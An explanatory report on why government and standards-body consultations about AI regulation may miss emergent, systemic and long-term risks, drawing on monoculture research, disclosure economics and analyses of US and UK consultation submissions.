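# Which AI Risks Industry Consultation Misses

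## What is industry consultation, and how can one tell that it missed a risk?

Industry consultation is any process in which a government or a standards body asks companies for their views before it makes policy. Governments in Washington, London and Brussels have consulted companies about rules for artificial intelligence, mostly because companies know how their products work and what a rule would cost them, and officials often don't. The OECD's *Stakeholder engagement in regulation*, which covers 38 mostly rich countries, adds that consultation lets officials test their assumptions and makes businesses more likely to comply with the resulting policy.

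Companies also bring their own point of view. A common claim is that they tell governments about risks to their own products and profits but leave out risks that build up slowly, across many firms, or only once a system is in wide use. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence for it is a risk's absence from the record, and a risk can be absent for several reasons, only some of which involve industry.

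### Who gets asked, and how

A request for information is the loosest form of consultation. A US agency publishes a list of questions before it has drafted a policy, and anyone may answer. The White House used one in 2025 to prepare its AI Action Plan. Respondents include companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens. Once an agency has drafted a rule, it publishes the text and invites comments. Anyone may still respond, but the discussion is now about clauses and definitions, which favours respondents with lawyers. In writing the draft, the agency has also largely settled which risks are up for discussion.

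The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), a consultation on a white paper (a statement of policy that comes before any bill), combined written comments with meetings. It drew 409 responses from businesses large and small, universities, charities, regulators, public bodies and members of the public. Officials also spoke to 364 people, mostly in roundtables, technical workshops and bilateral meetings. Officials choose whom to invite to a workshop, so attendance depends on whom they know and whom they seek out. The British officials tried to reach people they might hear from less often by holding roundtables on marginalised communities and public trust.

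Legislators pick a handful of witnesses for a hearing, usually executives, academics and heads of advocacy groups. They can ask follow-up questions when a witness gives a thin answer, which they can't do through a written notice.

Standards committees are probably the form of consultation that outsiders know least, but they matter in Europe because the EU's AI Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the finished standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter about a complaint over the process. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*,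 cites a headcount of their joint committee from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, 55% in all. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and a headcount doesn't show who argued for what. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, describes a later public enquiry stage, when stakeholders in any member country can comment on a draft without belonging to their national standards body.

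The campaigners also complained that there were no minutes of the meetings and no list of participants. The European Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that binds every participant. That answer does not help a researcher much, because without minutes nobody outside the meetings can tell which risks a member raised.

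### Five kinds of risk

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads patients' messages and sorts them by urgency. The software runs on a general-purpose model, one that can be used for many tasks and in many products, which the company rents from a large developer. Most of its rivals rent the same model. When the developer updates it, the new version starts to rank a common description of a stroke as routine. Hospitals across the country now overlook the same kind of patient at the same time, and switching to a rival's product usually doesn't fix the mistake.

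The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. Even models from separate developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

The hospital case can supply an example of each kind of risk.

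| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Operational risk | Failure in a company's own product or process | The software misreads a message, goes down for an hour or leaks patient records |
| Commercial risk | A threat to a company's revenue, costs, legal position or competitiveness, including the cost of regulation | A patient sues, or a new rule demands an expensive certificate |
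| Emergent risk | Behaviour or uses that appear only when people scale a system up, combine it with others or deploy it widely | Patients learn which words move them up the queue and teach each other, until the ranking means little |
| Systemic risk | A risk from the interaction of many firms or systems, so that no single firm's records show it | The shared model fails in every hospital at once |
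| Long-term risk | A risk whose main harm comes years or decades after the decision that causes it | Hospitals stop training nurses to judge urgency, and in twenty years nobody can check the software |

These categories overlap. To the company, the misranked stroke is an ordinary operational failure, and a submission that warns of "model errors" covers only part of the problem. It leaves out that everyone's errors happen at the same time, which a company cannot see in its own complaints log.

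The AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning than the ordinary one. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. If the hospitals all rented an older, cheaper model, their joint failure would be systemic in the ordinary sense but probably not in the legal one. A single advanced model that helped someone build a weapon could meet the legal definition, even though only one developer is involved. The rest of this report uses the full phrase "systemic risk under the AI Act"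 for the legal sense.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" in yet another way, for risks that result from wide deployment across society and the economy. Their "emerging risks", meaning any risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, are also different from emergent risks.

### Four places where a risk can drop out

Suppose the health ministry now issues a request for information on AI in hospitals, and its final rule doesn't mention the shared model. This could have happened in four ways.

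The company may not have known who the developer's other customers are, because its contract does not disclose them. Its submission therefore covers misread messages, privacy and downtime. The public submission is sensible but has a gap, and the company's internal papers would have the same gap.

The company may also have known about the risk and kept quiet. Suppose an engineer wrote a memo about the rivals' reliance on the same supplier, but somebody decided that the point would alarm customers, so the company sent the same submission it would have sent without the memo. Nobody can tell this case from honest ignorance using the public record alone. That takes a document from outside the consultation, such as the memo itself, an insurance contract or a warning to investors. Such documents are scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers know what safety problems came up during development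 and how their models did in internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed.

In another version the company does raise the risk, on page 14 of its submission, but officials leave it out when they condense several hundred responses into a summary that reads "respondents raised concerns about reliability". Anyone can catch this by comparing the submission with the summary, if the government publishes the submissions and not just a list of respondents. Outside checks on how officials handle consultations are weak in general. The OECD found that 33 of its 38 member countries have a body to oversee consultation, but only 15 oblige policymakers to consider that body's comments. Oversight and quality control scored lowest among the parts of consultation on new laws that the OECD measured, with an average of 0.38 out of 1.

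Finally, officials may record the risk and do nothing about it. The ministry's summary describes the shared model accurately, but the final rule only requires each vendor to test its own product. The consultation still surfaced the risk, because it put it on the record clearly enough for officials to act. They may have had a good reason not to, such as cost, or another regulator already working on it. It would be a mistake to count this as something companies failed to mention, because the decision not to act was the government's.

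So the claim about industry covers two cases that look alike from outside: companies didn't know about a risk, or they knew and didn't mention it. Risks that were lost inside government are much easier to document, so a researcher who relies on documents will tend to place more of the fault with officials, whatever the true shares.

### What it takes to prove an omission

It is easy to find a risk that a given submission leaves out. To show that consultation systematically misses a *kind* of risk, a researcher needs a list of risks drawn up by people outside the consultation. Without one, she will look for the dangers that already worry her and find some of them missing. The part of the list she uses should also be older than the consultation, because it would be unfair to blame companies for failing to mention in 2023 a danger that nobody described until 2025.

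She also needs other respondents to compare with. If, for example, 4 of 100 companies mention the shared-model failure and 5 of 100 universities, charities and unions do too, then hardly anybody was thinking about it, and industry is no worse than the rest. If 40 of the others mention it, there is a gap to explain. Real comparisons are rougher, because the other groups have their own interests and specialities. A union will write about jobs and a privacy charity about privacy, so a gap between companies and any single group may only reflect that group's purpose. It is better to compare companies with a mix of groups, such as the one that responded to the UK consultation.

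Responses also depend on what officials asked. In 2023 the UK government asked for views on its proposed principles, a duty on regulators to heed them, new central functions, legal responsibility along the supply chain, the regulation of foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) and a scheme for supervised trials. A company could answer all of these questions at length without mentioning a harm twenty years away. A comparison group that read the same questions only partly corrects for this, because the same wording can make the two groups' answers differ. For example, a question about compliance costs gives a company plenty to write and a charity almost nothing. If officials never asked about harm, they are at least partly responsible for the omission.

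### Two lists to check against

The largest existing list of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI risk repository* how they built it from documents that classify AI risks in general, excluding those about a single sector, place or type of risk. Database searches in April 2024, the reference lists of relevant papers and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns from the reviewers' choices and estimates when further reading is unlikely to turn up more relevant documents, and kept 43. Later suggestions from experts added 31 more. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 frameworks, verbatim where possible, and sorted 1,506 of them into 24 subdomains, which include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and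 AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The rest lacked detail or did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

Those totals are still the latest. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the database had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks in August 2024. It added 13 frameworks that December, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, for a total of 74. The page index of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the database, includes work from April 2026 but no newer version of the Repository. The group's *About Us* page still shows an older count of 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, so both sets of numbers are in circulation.

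The Repository's great strength for checking consultations is its breadth. Each entry also links to its source, so a researcher can limit the database to risks published before a given consultation opened. But the 1,725 entries come from partly overlapping frameworks, so one danger can appear many times under different names. The team read only English documents and did not extract and code every risk twice. Someone coding consultation responses has to sort new risks into subdomains, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way. Some of the frameworks are industry reports, so the list is not wholly independent of the companies it would be used to test. The Repository also gives no likelihood or severity, so missing a minor risk counts as much as missing a catastrophic one. For that reason, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from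 Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework, a document written specifically to list AI risks, covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Coverage ranges from 1 to 20, and only 7% of frameworks mention risks from many AI systems interacting. A company that names 8 subdomains in a reply to a government notice has covered as many as the average framework, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving out the other 16.

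The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists far fewer risks, with far more evidence for each. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The chapter on risks covers eight. Four involve malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), two are malfunctions (unreliability and loss of control), and two are systemic risks as the report defines them (effects on jobs and on human autonomy).

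Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition "following extensive consultation", dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. A researcher who used only the 2026 list would not notice that companies had said nothing about privacy. The draft also went to 18 industry reviewers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers kept full discretion over the text, so this is a mild worry, but a risk that all of those companies overlook could in principle be missing from the list too. The evidence stops in December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

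The hospital case fits neither list well. Bengio and colleagues discuss the shared model among the institutional challenges in their chapter on risk management, so someone who used only the eight headings as a checklist would miss it. The Repository has no subdomain for it. The nearest is probably "lack of capability or robustness", which also covers ordinary product failures, so a company that reported only its own misread messages would get credit for raising the shared-model problem. Anyone testing for systemic risks therefore has to add a category for failures that many firms share, and decide what counts as a mention before reading the submissions.

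## Why would a company not see a risk, or not report it?

A company that leaves a risk out of its submission has either not noticed it or decided not to report it. Officials need to know which, because pressing a company harder won't help if it hasn't noticed the risk. Worked examples can show how strong each cause might be, though their numbers are invented for illustration.

### A failure too rare for any one firm

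Suppose 50 firms sell AI software, and each has 1,000 deployments (hospitals, shops or offices that run its product). Each year, one serious kind of failure occurs in one deployment in 10,000. Each firm averages 0.1 cases a year and has about a 90% chance of seeing none. The industry as a whole has about five cases a year, but mostly at different firms. There is only about a 21% chance that at least one firm sees two or more in the same year.

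In a typical year, about 45 firms see nothing and about five see one odd event each. A single event doesn't look like a pattern, and the firm may think the customer set the product up badly. It will probably fix the fault, close the complaint and never think of telling a ministry. A firm that wanted to see two cases before taking the problem seriously would wait twenty years on average.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After a year without a case in 1,000 deployments, a firm can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true rate. The firm can truthfully write that it has had no such failures, and an official who reads dozens of these statements may conclude that the failure doesn't happen. If only ten of the 50 firms respond, there is a 37% chance that none of the ten has had a case. Combining all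 the firms' logs would reveal the problem within a year or so. Incident reporting is based on this idea, but firms usually write their consultation submissions separately.

The developer whose model the firms rent is better placed, since it could in principle hear of all five cases. Some evidence for this kind of gap comes from a different setting. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm to the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. Companies had already warned of that type of risk in 58% of incidents where they had provided the AI system, but in only 24% where they had just deployed somebody else's. This fits the idea that deployers see less, but doesn't prove it. Another possible explanation, which Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, is that deployers cover AI under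 general warnings about product defects.

### A failure that hits everyone on the same day

Companies can also miss a risk when failures are frequent. Suppose each of the 50 firms has a bad day on 1% of days, or three or four times a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 fail on a given day is 1 in 10 to the power of 100, which is practically impossible. Three or more firms would fail together on only about five days a year. But if all 50 firms use one model that fails as a whole, each firm still has three or four bad days a year, but they all fall on the same days, when no customer anywhere has a working product.

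A firm can't tell, even from a decade of its own logs, whether its bad days were also bad days for other firms. Comparing the dates of its bad days with a rival's for a year would nearly settle the question, because two independent firms would share a bad day about once in 27 years, while two firms using the same model would share every one. Banks faced a version of this problem, because each bank's risk model covered only that bank's own positions.

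A complete outage of a big model is easy to notice because it makes the news, but a company can miss an error that nobody recognises at the time, such as the misranked stroke in the hospital example.

### Do AI systems really fail together?

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for the general problem of many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected failure.

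In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both firms use the algorithm, the second relies on the same ranking as the first, with the same mistakes, whereas a separate human evaluator would give it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

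Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can outweigh the gain in accuracy under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. (A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still leave everyone better off.) A firm that tested the algorithm against its own recruiters would correctly find that the algorithm was better, and could report this to a government in good faith. Only someone who added up both firms' hires would see the loss.

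It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. In a related model of a hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects to the common fear that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If firms hire one after another, a candidate the first firm passes over may top the list by the time the third firm chooses.

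That fear has some support in real data, however. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, to screen candidates through online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. An applicant would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues note that studies of a single employer can't detect this pattern, because they don't follow applicants from one firm to the next.

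The vendor, pymetrics, had the combined data and still missed a different problem. Its researchers had compared racial groups across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions one at a time, about 11% of those they could test showed a legally relevant disadvantage for Black applicants. So even a company with data from a whole market may overlook a risk if it combines the data in the wrong way.

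Buying from a different supplier may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A customer who bought both as a precaution would have gained almost no protection and had no way of knowing it.

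Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predict only about 2%. Comparing suppliers two at a time would therefore underestimate the risk that all of them fail together. But the result rests on 17 problems, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would produce the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had leading models judge which of two answers was better, reports an error correlation of 0.42 between models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on forecasting questions among models from three providers, including the rather old GPT-4o.

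AI models don't always fail together in tests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), while those of a cluster of other models were closely correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Two models may both fail a very hard question only because it is hard. The evidence is probably strong enough that a firm shouldn't assume its rivals' AI will fail at different times from its own, but it doesn't give a general figure for how often they fail together.

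### When reporting doesn't pay

Now suppose the firm does know about the risk. If it reports, officials will write a rule, and the rule will make the harm less likely but cost the firm money. The firm gains from reporting only if

*its share of the harm × the size of the harm × the fall in probability > its cost of compliance.*

If a disaster would do $10 billion of harm, a rule that cuts its probability by one percentage point has an expected benefit to society of $100 million. A firm that would bear 0.5% of the harm gets $0.5 million of that benefit. If complying with the rule would cost the firm $2 million, it would lose $1.5 million by reporting the risk and prompting the rule, so it stays silent.

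The $100 million is the benefit before subtracting the cost of complying with the rule. If ten firms each spend $2 million to comply, the rule costs $20 million and is plainly worth having. If 50 firms have to comply, it costs $100 million and society only breaks even. A firm that doesn't report a risk may therefore be sparing everyone a bad rule, but officials who don't know about the risk can't judge whether the rule would be worth its cost.

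With these numbers, reporting pays only if the firm would bear at least 2% of the harm. Its share is often far higher for a fault in its own product, because its customers leave and its patients sue, but may be close to zero for a harm spread over the whole public. A firm also can't lose more than it is worth, so a company worth $100 million would bear at most 1% of the harm from a $10 billion disaster, even if it caused all of it.

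The calculation assumes that a report is certain to produce a rule. If a report raised the chance of a rule by only 10 percentage points, the firm's expected gain and expected compliance cost would both shrink to a tenth, and it would still stay silent. The firm's decision could change if a rule were coming anyway. It would then pay the $2 million whether or not it reported the risk, so it might as well tell officials what it knows and try to influence the rule's details.

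Investor filings are roughly consistent with companies reporting the harm they bear themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies named the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. The gap is hard to blame on a few unusually secretive firms, because it also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had warned beforehand of the relevant type of risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and zero.

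US law asks companies to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would find important. A filing that leaves out damage to the press may therefore comply fully with the law, and the same company might answer a ministry's question about the press differently. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether the missing harms cost the companies nothing or cost them something they didn't disclose. Fraud doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because the researchers expected it to threaten companies directly, yet 42% of fraud incidents never had a matching warning.

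Firms also share an interest in staying silent. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, point out that a regulator can use what it learns from one firm to regulate all of them, so firms may punish a rival that talks. A former vice president of a large retailer told them that after the company cooperated with regulators, trade association leaders made personal attacks and competitors sometimes tried to delay its new buildings. This is one anonymous interview from another industry, so it shows that such punishment happens but not how common it is.

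A company may also not see a risk because it has chosen not to look for it. Coglianese and colleagues note that a firm may prefer not to produce information that would create pressure for expensive changes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that unless the law requires AI developers to document dangers, they have an incentive to suppress the documentation. A company that never tested for a problem can truthfully say it knows of none. Its internal papers would look like those of a company that had honestly overlooked the risk, so even a researcher who obtained them could mistake the decision not to test for an oversight.

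### Why officials can't simply assume the worst

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that companies shouldn't be able to hide a risk by staying silent. Suppose five vendors each know their own product's yearly risk of a serious failure. The risks are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and officials regulate a vendor more strictly the riskier they think its product is. If every vendor stays silent, officials assume each has the average risk, 3%. The vendors with 1% and 2% do better by publishing their figures, so they publish. The vendors still silent now average 4%, so the vendor with 3% publishes too. The last two average 4.5%, so the vendor with 4% publishes. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and officials can work out that its risk is 5%. Economists call this unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the same reasoning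 for firms in general.

If a company that omitted a risk from a consultation were treated as though it had the worst possible case of that risk, nobody would need to worry about its incentives to report. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list what this argument requires: disclosure must be verifiable and cost nothing, the company must always have the information, and its audience must know that it does.

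That last condition fails here. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information even when doing so would not affect their firm's future earnings. The answer, as another lecture from Duke University (2025) explains, is that a silent manager may have no news. The audience therefore has to give silent managers the benefit of the doubt, and some managers with bad news take advantage of this.

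Suppose only half of all vendors have tested their products, and officials can't tell which half. The untested vendors, whose risk averages 3%, have nothing to publish. Vendors that tested and found a risk of 1%, 2% or 3% still publish, but those that found 4% or 5% stay silent and pass for untested. Officials who reason correctly will estimate a silent vendor's risk at about 3.4%, so they will underestimate the risk of a vendor at 5% even though nobody has made a mistake. If 90% of vendors had tested, only those at 5% would stay silent, and officials would estimate a silent vendor's risk at about 4.3%.

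The two causes reinforce each other, because the harder a risk is for a single firm to observe, the safer it is to conceal. In the example of the rare failure, about 90% of firms have seen no case. Even if every firm that had seen one hid it, an official reading a submission that doesn't mention the failure should think it about 90% likely that the firm has nothing to report.

This problem is worse for real officials, because they often don't know whether a company has already dealt with a risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 13 top-100 companies that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged the risk of AI acting against human goals. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company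 may recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing anything about it, so these omissions may not reflect neglect.

People also seem to be less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold information and another had to guess it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many guessers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Officials rarely get such feedback. They may run one consultation on a subject and find out years later, if ever, what a company knew at the time.

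### Lawsuits, trade secrets and distant harms

Reporting a risk can also hurt a company even if no new rule follows. A submission is dated evidence that the company knew about a danger. If the hospital software vendor warns a ministry that its product misranks strokes, a patient harmed later could use that warning in a lawsuit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported legal protection for companies that share such information, arguing that companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress it.

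In theory, raising the damages for concealing a risk may not lead to more disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) reviews a model by Dye in which a seller may know something bad about an asset, and higher damages for hiding it make the seller less likely to disclose it. This is roughly because buyers who expect compensation worry less about silence and so pay a silent seller more. By contrast, the same review cites a model in which lower litigation risk leads to less disclosure of very bad news, provided silence doesn't hurt the firm's reputation too much. Both models are about sellers and buyers, so they are limited evidence of what an AI company would do.

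Trade secrets also discourage disclosure. To explain convincingly why a model might fail, a developer may have to describe how it built the model, and competitors can read that description in a public consultation. A company may therefore keep quiet when its news isn't terrible but isn't good enough to justify revealing its methods, and officials can't tell it from a company hiding something awful. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers share information about how they build and deploy their models only with government. Other developers and outside experts could still receive reports, with the company's name removed where it might damage a reputation. A report on a safety incident would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design, training methods and data. This would help protect secrets that aren't needed to understand the danger,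 but it would help less where the danger lies in the training method itself.

Companies have less reason to report a risk when the harm is far off. Suppose the $10 billion disaster in the same example is twenty years away. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year values its $0.5 million gain at about $74,000 today, while the $2 million in compliance costs starts at once. A government that discounts at 3% still values the $100 million benefit at about $55 million. The delay therefore cuts the value of the company's gain by about 85% and the value of the public benefit by about 45%. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years, or a start-up that may not exist in five, has even less reason to care. These discount rates, like the other figures, are invented, and some AI companies may well plan further ahead than the governments that consult them.

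### Reasons to speak up

The same reasoning gives several grounds for expecting companies to report risks, and sometimes to report too many.

Companies know the most about their own products. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration spent weeks in the laboratory trying to show that cigarette makers added nicotine, found nothing useful, and then learned much more from people inside the industry. A company that tests its own models can likewise discover a danger before any outsider thinks of it. The first credible warning of a new kind of failure may well come from industry, though a company can also misuse its knowledge to overwhelm officials with technical detail.

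Companies may also fear a disaster that somebody else causes. One firm's accident could turn the public against AI or lead a government to ban a whole class of products, and careful firms would then lose business too. If a firm would lose $1 billion from such a backlash, a rule that cut the probability of one by one percentage point would be worth $10 million to it, five times the compliance cost in the earlier example. The largest firms have the strongest reason to warn because they have the most to lose, and this reason applies to the same systemic and long-term risks that companies supposedly leave out.

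Finally, a rule that hurts every company may hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two firms each decide whether to reveal information to a regulator. Higher numbers are better, and Firm A's result comes first.

| What the firms do | Firms with equal interests | Firm B gains from a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
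| Only A reveals | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

If the firms have equal interests, each does best by staying quiet as long as the other does. But if Firm B can get a payoff of 11 by revealing the risk alone, it will reveal it no matter what Firm A does. Firm A, expecting this, will also reveal the risk to get 4 instead of 0. Even two firms with equal interests may reveal the risk if each suspects that the other is like Firm B.

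In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays were resisting a ban on CFCs, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson then announced that it would remove CFCs from all its products, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. It used CFCs in only a small fraction of its aerosols and had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, so a ban would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Large makers of dietary supplements similarly gave the Food and Drug Administration information because they hoped new rules would restrain less responsible firms. Coglianese and colleagues chose these cases to show how regulators can get firms to share information, so we can't use them to estimate how often firms do.

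A company that would profit from a rule has a reason to report even a risk that doesn't exist. If the rule costs it $2 million but brings in $5 million by driving away competitors, the company gains $3 million even if the rule prevents no harm. An official who suspects this motive still has to check the risk, because it may be real. S.C. Johnson had the same motive, and CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

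## Which AI risks did companies name in US and UK consultations, and which did others name?

Two large consultations make it possible to check whether companies mostly report the harms they would bear themselves. If they do, their submissions should focus on threats to their own products and profits, and other people's submissions should look different. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy, and then published 10,068 responses. Two years earlier the UK government asked the public 33 questions about its AI white paper, including whether the paper's principles covered the risks of AI. The US responses are more useful because anyone can read them and several teams have sorted them by who wrote them.

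### A question about dominance

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked for "priority policy actions needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It also aimed to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and said the previous administration's order on safe AI had hampered them. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance had been clear about moving away from "hand-wringing about safety". After reading this, someone who wants to influence the plan will probably write about power stations and permits before harm, whether they work for a chip maker or a civil rights group.

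The notice listed about 20 topics that a response could cover, including risks, cybersecurity, data privacy and safety standards. But officials wanted concrete policy actions in no more than 15 pages, so respondents had little reason to mention a danger if they had no remedy to propose. Officials also warned that they might post responses online and told respondents to leave out confidential business information.

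The ban on confidential information affects companies much more than charities, which seldom have trade secrets. Companies may also have been more eager to please an administration that was deciding on export controls and on what AI the government would buy. So the notice probably discouraged companies more than others from discussing risk.

In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), the White House office that ran the first consultation, published a notice asking which federal regulations hinder AI innovation or adoption. This left even less room to raise risks, because it's hard to answer that question by describing a danger without arguing that an existing rule makes it worse.

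### What companies raised

The widest count of what organisations asked for is in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank. IFP found 721 submissions from organisations, sorted the organisations into ten types and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations. Each recommendation has one or more of 20 topic tags.

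Frontier developers wrote more than other organisations about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Industry associations also emphasised infrastructure and deregulation. Other AI companies focused on government procurement and AI's effects on markets, and IFP doesn't report any topics that they avoided.

"Evidence of risks" is IFP's tag for proposals to find out how dangerous AI is, such as standard safety tests, incident reporting and research into how models work. It covers 605 recommendations, about 13% of the total, compared with 1,129 for infrastructure, 462 for basic science and 194 for export controls. So organisations in general did give advice on how to learn about risks, despite the wording of the notice. The companies best placed to supply the evidence gave relatively little of that advice, which is probably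 the most direct support in the American record for the common claim.

This finding is still limited. IFP counted recommendations, not warnings, so a developer that described a danger and asked for stricter export controls might appear only under export controls. IFP calls the differences between types of organisation moderate. Very few companies train frontier models, so one or two long submissions could skew the group's results.

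Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, closely read 45 submissions: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They found that industry, with the notable exception of Anthropic, rarely advocated for safety, by which they mean a concern with long-term and catastrophic risk.

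Companies wrote at length about commercial risk. Google, Meta and OpenAI all warned about a patchwork of state laws. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, opposed making developers pay for harm that others do with their models, and called compulsory algorithm impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Andreessen Horowitz, a larger investor, objected to rules based on "speculative fear" and wanted the government to instead punish people who misuse AI. This would in effect leave long-term risks out of policy until somebody suffers harm, so at least one firm had considered such risks and rejected them as a basis for rules.

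Companies also wrote a lot about security. CrowdStrike warned that AI lets unskilled attackers do what only governments could do before. Microsoft described emerging threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and Intel asked for hardware that protects data while a computer is working on it. These threats also affect people other than the companies and their customers. For example, a criminal with a government's hacking ability can attack a hospital.

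However, CrowdStrike, Intel and Microsoft described dangers to officials that their own products address. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, Intel sells chips, and Microsoft sells classified cloud services to the government. Similarly, S.C. Johnson had a substitute for CFCs ready when it broke with the rest of its industry. The warnings may still be true, but the pattern suggests that companies will raise a public danger more readily when they can sell a remedy for it, and nobody makes much money from preventing twenty hospitals from relying on the same model.

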